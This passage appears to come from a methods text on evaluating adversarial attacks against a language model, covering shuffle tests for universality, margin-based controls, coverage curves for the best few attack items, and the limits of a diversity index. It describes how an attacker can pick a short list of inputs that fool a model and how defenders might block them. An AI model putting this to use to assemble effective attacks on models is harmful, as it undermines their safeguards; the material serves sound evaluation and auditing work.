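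| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Success rate | 5/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Item a works on five of the six inputs. Shuffling the ones and zeros within each row can test whether it is really better than the other items. This keeps the number of successes on each input the same, so fragile inputs stay fragile, but it breaks any link between successes and particular items. In about 14% of all possible shuffles, at least one item succeeds on five or more inputs, so six inputs are too few to rule out luck. With hundreds of inputs, a computer can do several thousand random shuffles and compare the best item's real success rate with the best rate in each shuffle.

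The shuffles test whether items differ, not whether any of them is universal. If 50 names each fool the model on 90% of questions, every name is universal, but the shuffled matrices will look much like the real one. A name that succeeds on 12% of questions when all the others succeed on 2% will easily pass the shuffle test without being universal. An item's column average shows whether it works on most inputs.

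A third comparison groups the inputs by their margin before the attack. Suppose a name succeeds on 55% of all questions, the control names succeed on 52%, and neither succeeds on questions with large margins. The name meets the definition of universal, but almost any other name would have worked about as well, and the weakness is in the model's uncertain answers. If the name instead also changes many confident answers that the control names don't change, then the name itself has an effect.

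The margins have to come from the model under attack. Khan and colleagues found that storing a model's parameters less precisely could change which questions were fragile. The rank correlation between the questions' flip rates in the original and 4-bit versions was only 0.20 for the smaller model and 0.64 for the larger one.

### Coverage by the best few items

An attacker may not need one item that works on most inputs if a short list does the job. To measure this, one can calculate the largest share of inputs that any $k$ items cover between them:

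$$C(k) = \max_{|S| = k} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \in S} A_{ij}$$

Here $S$ is a set of $k$ items, and the inner maximum is 1 if at least one of them fools the model on input $i$. In the matrix above, item a alone covers five of the six inputs, so $C(1) = 5/6$. Item b has the second-highest success rate, but adding it covers no new inputs because a already works on inputs 1 to 3. Adding c instead covers all six, so $C(2) = 1$, even though c works on only one input. The most useful second item is the one that adds the most new inputs, and it may have a low success rate.

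If the attacker stops at the first success on each input, the index of the resulting log depends on the order in which the attacker tries the items, even when the matrix is the same. If the attacker tries a and then c, a gets five successes and c gets one, for an index of 0.28. If the order is d, b, a, c, the counts are one, two, two and one, and the index is 0.72. The model, inputs, items and coverage curve are the same in both cases.

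For long lists, checking every set of $k$ items takes too much computation. A common shortcut is to add, at each step, the item that covers the most inputs not yet covered, which always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. The attacker should choose the items on one set of inputs and measure their coverage on another, because coverage measured on the inputs used to choose the items will be overestimated.

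If the curve starts high and then flattens, one item accounts for most of the successes. If it rises slowly, each item works on its own small group of inputs, and the attacker needs a long list. Fragile inputs can also produce a curve that starts high, so the curve should be plotted next to the one for the control names. If the two are almost the same, the recurring names are not meaningfully more effective than the controls. The curve doesn't show how many substitutes a universal item has, because 50 interchangeable universal names give the same curve as one. A defender who wants to block the names one by one needs that number, which the column averages show.

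### Remaining uses of the index

The Gini–Simpson index is still useful for describing an attack's successes. If it is low, a developer could stop most of the recorded attacks by blocking a few items. In the example with 80 attempts, blocking one name would remove eight of the ten successes. But an attacker could do equally well with any of the other names, so the protection would last only until the attacker changed the list.

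The index can also help an auditor decide what to test. Items that recur in the log are convenient candidates for a crossed test, provided that the auditor also tests some rarely tried ones. If two models are tested with the same items on the same inputs in the same proportions, with one attempt per input, a clear difference between their indices can't come from the sampling. It would show that the models respond differently to the items, but not how often any item works.
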